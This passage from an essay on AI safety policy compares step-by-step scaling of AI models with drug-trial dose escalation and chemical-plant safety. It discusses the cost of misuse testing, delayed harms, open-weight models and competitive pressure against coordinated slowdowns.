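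A more serious difference is that dose escalation usually finds the limit by crossing it. In the simulations, two or three patients per trial suffered serious toxicity. Researchers accept this because the patients have consented and the harm is limited to them. Schons observes that drugs have little or no history of harming people who don't take them, while AI could seriously harm bystanders. Chemical plants are a closer comparison because accidents can hurt people nearby, as the T2 explosion did, but even an explosion has a limited radius. If crossing a capability threshold could cause a catastrophe, a developer needs to find the limit before reaching it, as chemists do with calorimetry.

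Drug trials are also a poor model for misuse, because they do not test what a determined attacker could do with the product. Schons estimates that testers would need about 3,000 attempts without a success to be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 groups with about $1 million each could get dangerous help from a model. At $1 million an attempt, this would cost about $3 billion. No developer could afford that after every step, so developers would have to rely on cheaper proxies.

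Delayed harm is a problem in both fields. In a 1993 trial, the antiviral drug fialuridine caused five deaths and two liver transplants, although studies in several animal species had shown no sign of danger. The damage appeared only after weeks of treatment. Researchers can allow for some delay by waiting between doses, and a developer could similarly monitor a model in limited use before training the next one. But no waiting period is long enough for a model with public weights, because other people can keep improving it.

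Competition makes it harder for AI developers to scale up slowly. A drug company can run careful trials without falling behind partly because regulators require them of its rivals too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that US companies and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would let China take the lead. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes that developers pause together after a model fails a safety evaluation, and OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast training compute grows. Nardo's *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* (2023) proposed a limit of about 58% growth a year, far below the recent rate of about fivefold a year.

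The AI Futures Project argues that a slowdown in the US alone would still be worthwhile, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to steal or learn from. How much this would reduce the disadvantage of acting alone depends on how much Chinese progress relies on American models. Without an agreement or a law, a developer that pauses after every step has to judge whether the extra safety is worth letting a less careful rival get ahead.
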